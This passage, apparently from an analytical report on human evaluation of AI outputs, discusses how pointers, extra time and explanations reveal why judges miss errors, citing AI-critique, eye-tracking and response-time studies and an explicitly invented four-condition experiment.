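The design itself may also affect the results, because people may stick to their first answer or change it only because someone has asked them again. Bago and colleagues tested this by comparing the final answers with those of the baseline group, who answered only once. On neutral headlines, the baseline group told true from false better than people giving their second answer. It also did better on political headlines that went against the participant's own party, but not on those that suited it. The first answer apparently held some people back, so the design probably underestimates the benefit of thinking longer. On neutral headlines, the gap between true and false was 0.61 wider in the baseline group than in the hurried first answers, compared with a difference of 0.47 between the same people's first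 and final answers.

The influence could be stronger if participants can see their first answer while giving the second. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, which compared several techniques, the second screen showed participants their first answer and asked them to revise or confirm it. Participants in that experiment met the five-second limit for the first answer only 24% of the time, and their median time was nine seconds. In Bago and colleagues' study, participants missed the deadline in only 4.1% of cases. Even full compliance would not guarantee that people answered without deliberating. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* notes that nobody has established how short a deadline or how heavy a memory load must be to prevent deliberation.

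### Pointing to the flaw

An experimenter can show the judge the decisive line without changing the time limit. If she then rejects the wrong answer, she could understand the line and probably hadn't paid attention to it before. If she still accepts the answer, inattention was probably not the only problem.

In an early experiment with this kind of help, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Some people worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms written by a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to make hard to detect. People working alone found this flaw 27% of the time, and people who saw the criticisms found it 45% of the time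 (standard error of 5 points for each).

No one had a time limit, and people with the criticisms took only slightly longer, mainly because they wrote more. A deadline therefore cannot explain why those working alone missed so much. People were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may explain part of it. Some had probably never read the sentence that exposed the flaw, and recognised the problem once a criticism mentioned it.

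People might also have adopted whatever the model suggested. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries judge every criticism. The writers considered 71% valid when people had the model's help and 73% when they did not, so the help did not make people noticeably less selective. The eight criticisms may not have mentioned some of the planted flaws that people still missed, so the 45% doesn't show how well people respond to a criticism of the right flaw.

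However, a criticism does more than direct attention. In one example, a story praising a quiet king who does all the work himself ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. This would help a judge who had overlooked the name, but also one who had read it without thinking about what it implied. Even a judge who had never heard of the game could trust the criticism.

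Highlighting the name without explaining it would be a purer test of attention, but people often can't see why a highlighted word matters. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of AI systems that identify fake reviews, most participants disliked word highlighting. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". The study collected opinions rather than measuring accuracy, but such requests suggest that drawing these participants' attention to words was not enough.

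*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested help that supplies the reasoning. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, while they could see an AI system's prediction.

| What people saw | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% |
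| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more of the right predictions and corrected more of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling right from wrong predictions. LSAT questions mainly test reasoning about material on the page, so shallow reasoning plausibly caused the misses that the explanations prevented. But none of the four groups saw only a highlighted sentence, so the explanations may have helped partly by directing people's attention.

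Help of this kind could also mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out the relevant parts of the evidence for a fact-checking verdict. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw none. But it also warns that evidence chosen selectively or quoted out of context could be very persuasive, just as the genuine quotation about the Belphins persuaded Wen and colleagues' evaluator.

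A final verdict may not reveal everything a person noticed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct rating (17%). The revisions alone would suggest that the experts hardly noticed the errors, so a test of attention should also ask people directly what they think is wrong.

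One difficulty with treating a pointer as a test of attention is that it also saves the judge searching time, so it may correct a miss caused by the time limit rather than by inattention. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent on editing. The simplest remedy is to use material that judges can easily read within the limit, so that a pointer saves little time. For longer documents, the experimenter could measure how long people take to find the line without a pointer and deduct this from the time allowed to judges who receive one.

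A judge who sees a pointer also learns that the line is important. If she had already read the definition on page 8 of the lease, seeing it highlighted may make her think harder about it, and the experimenter would mistake her shallow reasoning for inattention. Highlighting several lines, only one of them decisive, would weaken this effect. Correct answers should have highlights too, since judges could otherwise learn to reject any answer that has one.

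To find out how much reasoning a judge needs, the experimenter can give different judges different amounts of help. For the lease, one group might see only the definition highlighted, and a second group both the definition and the start date. A third might also be asked whether the initial term is over, and a fourth might get a full explanation of why the answer is wrong. If most corrections come with the first highlight, inattention was probably the main cause. If they come only with the question, judges had the facts in view but had not combined them. Corrections that come only with the full explanation are harder to interpret, because judges may simply have trusted it. The experimenter could measure how often that happens by attaching false explanations to correct answers.

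### Where people looked and how quickly they answered

Radiologists have studied a similar problem with eye trackers. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked while they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that may be cancer. They sorted the missed nodules by how long the radiologist's gaze had rested within 2.8 degrees of each one.

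| Type of error | Gaze near the nodule | Share of errors | Closest cause for a judge of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | None | about 30% | Inattention, or no time to look |
| Recognition | Less than 600 milliseconds | about 25% | Inattention |
| Decision | More than 600 milliseconds | about 45% | Shallow reasoning or a knowledge gap |

The radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed, so telling them to look everywhere would not have been enough. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* makes the same point about misses in general.

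The line between recognition and decision errors is less reliable. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off will put some errors in the wrong category. A radiologist might need a full second to recognise a faint nodule, for example. Raising the cut-off would move some errors from decision to recognition, though perhaps not most of them. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that when radiologists looked at a nodule but missed it, they looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average.

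The shares also depend on the task and on how people search. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a study of lung CT scans with relatively few decision errors, and one of virtual flights through the colon in which readers almost never failed to look at the target. Among people reading CT scans, search errors made up 60% of misses for those who scanned across each slice, but 30% for those who kept their eyes on one region while scrolling through the slices. We therefore can't assume that 55% of a judge's misses in a lease or a computer program come from inattention.

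Gaze is harder to interpret when people are reading. A judge may look at the definition of "initial term" for two seconds while thinking about something else. Gaze records are most informative when they show that she never looked at the definition, but even then the experimenter must check whether she had time to. If a screen log shows that she finished with 40 seconds left and never opened page 8, the time limit was not the reason she missed it.

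Gaze records can also be used to show people where to look again without giving them any reasoning. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reviews research in which radiologists looked at an image a second time with feedback based on where their eyes had lingered. The feedback didn't tell them what was in those areas, and their performance improved by 16%. Some of the improvement may have come just from looking twice.

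Response times are an easier way to detect inattention. Researchers who study educational tests set a minimum time for each question and treat any faster answer as a rapid guess. In low-stakes tests, rapid guesses are scattered throughout, and Wise and Kong (2005) took them as a sign that people were not making an effort. Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, argues that very short times indicate disengagement even when the stakes are high. But people also guess quickly when they are about to run out of time, so an experimenter who sets a limit should check when the quick answers occur. Time pressure probably explains why a judge with ten minutes for 20 questions rushes the last four, but it can't explain an answer given after three seconds when the limit for that question is 90.

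A reading test like the one Bago and De Neys used to set their deadline could also supply the minimum time. If hardly anyone can read an answer in less than eight seconds, a judge who approves it after three has not read it. This catches only the most obvious inattention, because a judge who spends all the available time on the wrong page would still pass.

### An invented experiment with four conditions

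Combining extra time, pointers and missing facts in one experiment would allow more precise conclusions. Suppose judges have 45 seconds to choose between two answers about a 100-word text, which most people can read in about 25 seconds. The researchers collect 400 misses and randomly assign 100 to each of four conditions. The same judge then answers the same question again under the assigned condition. All the numbers are made up.

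| Second attempt | Misses corrected out of 100 | Gain over repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit | 30 | – |
| Same limit, with a pointer to the decisive line | 50 | 20 |
| More time | 65 | 35 |
| More time and the missing fact | 85 | 55 |

If judges repeated only the questions they got wrong, they could infer that their first answer was wrong and, with only two options, would know the right one. The researchers therefore also have judges repeat questions they got right, with the same kinds of help.

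The condition that only repeats the question is essential because judges who guess will often change their answer by chance. Suppose all 100 misses in a condition were guesses and extra time had no effect. About 50 judges would still choose the right answer on the second attempt, and without the repeat condition the researchers would credit the extra time with those corrections. In the invented results, they would credit it with 65 corrections instead of 35. This is regression to the mean, as with the HARD questions in QuALITY. It also affects the questions that judges first got right, since those who guessed will now get about half of them wrong.

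The 30 corrections in the repeat condition may not all be luck. They could come from 60 judges who guessed both times, or from fewer guessers and some judges who noticed something on the second reading. A repeat under the same limit also gives the judge another 45 seconds, so subtracting those corrections removes some real benefit of time along with the luck.

If the pointer corrects only inattention, the 20 misses it fixes are those in which the judge could use the line once she noticed it. More time fixes 15 more misses than the pointer does, and these are the most likely to reflect shallow reasoning. Also supplying the fact fixes another 20, which suggests that the judge didn't know it. The last 15 remain wrong, perhaps because the judge misunderstood the question, refused to reconsider, or had good reasons to disagree with the official answer.

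These conclusions depend on several assumptions. One is that more time helps every judge whom the pointer would help, but some judges might never notice the line however long they had. If none of the pointer's 20 extra corrections would also have happened with more time, a pointer could not have produced any of the 35 corrections credited to time, and the estimate for shallow reasoning would rise from 15 to as much as 35. Another assumption is that supplying the missing fact adds only knowledge. Telling a judge the statutory minimum term also reminds her that the term matters, so some of the last 20 corrections may have come from the reminder. A fifth condition, with more time and a pointer but no fact, would help to check this.

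Guessing makes even the minimum interpretation uncertain. Suppose that, until they get the help they need, some judges guess afresh on each attempt while others keep choosing the same wrong answer. Help then raises a settled judge's chance of being right from 0% to 100%, but a guesser's only from 50% to 100%. Two very different mixtures of causes would therefore produce exactly the results above.

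| Cause of the miss | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 20 settled | 40 guessing |
| Shallow reasoning | 15 settled | 5 settled, 20 guessing |
| Knowledge gap | 40 guessing | 20 settled |
| None of the help works | 5 settled, 20 guessing | 15 settled |

Both mixtures contain 60 guessers, so repetition corrects 30 misses in each. The pointer adds 20 corrections in each. In the first mixture it helps 20 settled judges, and in the second it helps 40 guessers, half of whom would have been right anyway. Yet knowledge gaps are twice as common as inattention in the first mixture and half as common in the second. In general, a kind of help that adds 20 corrections resolves the cause of between 20 and 40 misses.

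Asking the same question several times under the same time limit would help distinguish judges who are guessing from those who have settled on an answer, because guessers' answers should vary. Asking judges to rate their confidence and letting them abstain would also help.

The samples would also need to be larger. With 100 misses per condition, each from a different judge, the 35-point gain from more time has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 15-point difference between more time and the pointer has a margin of nearly 14 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. With 400 misses per condition, that margin would be about 7 points.
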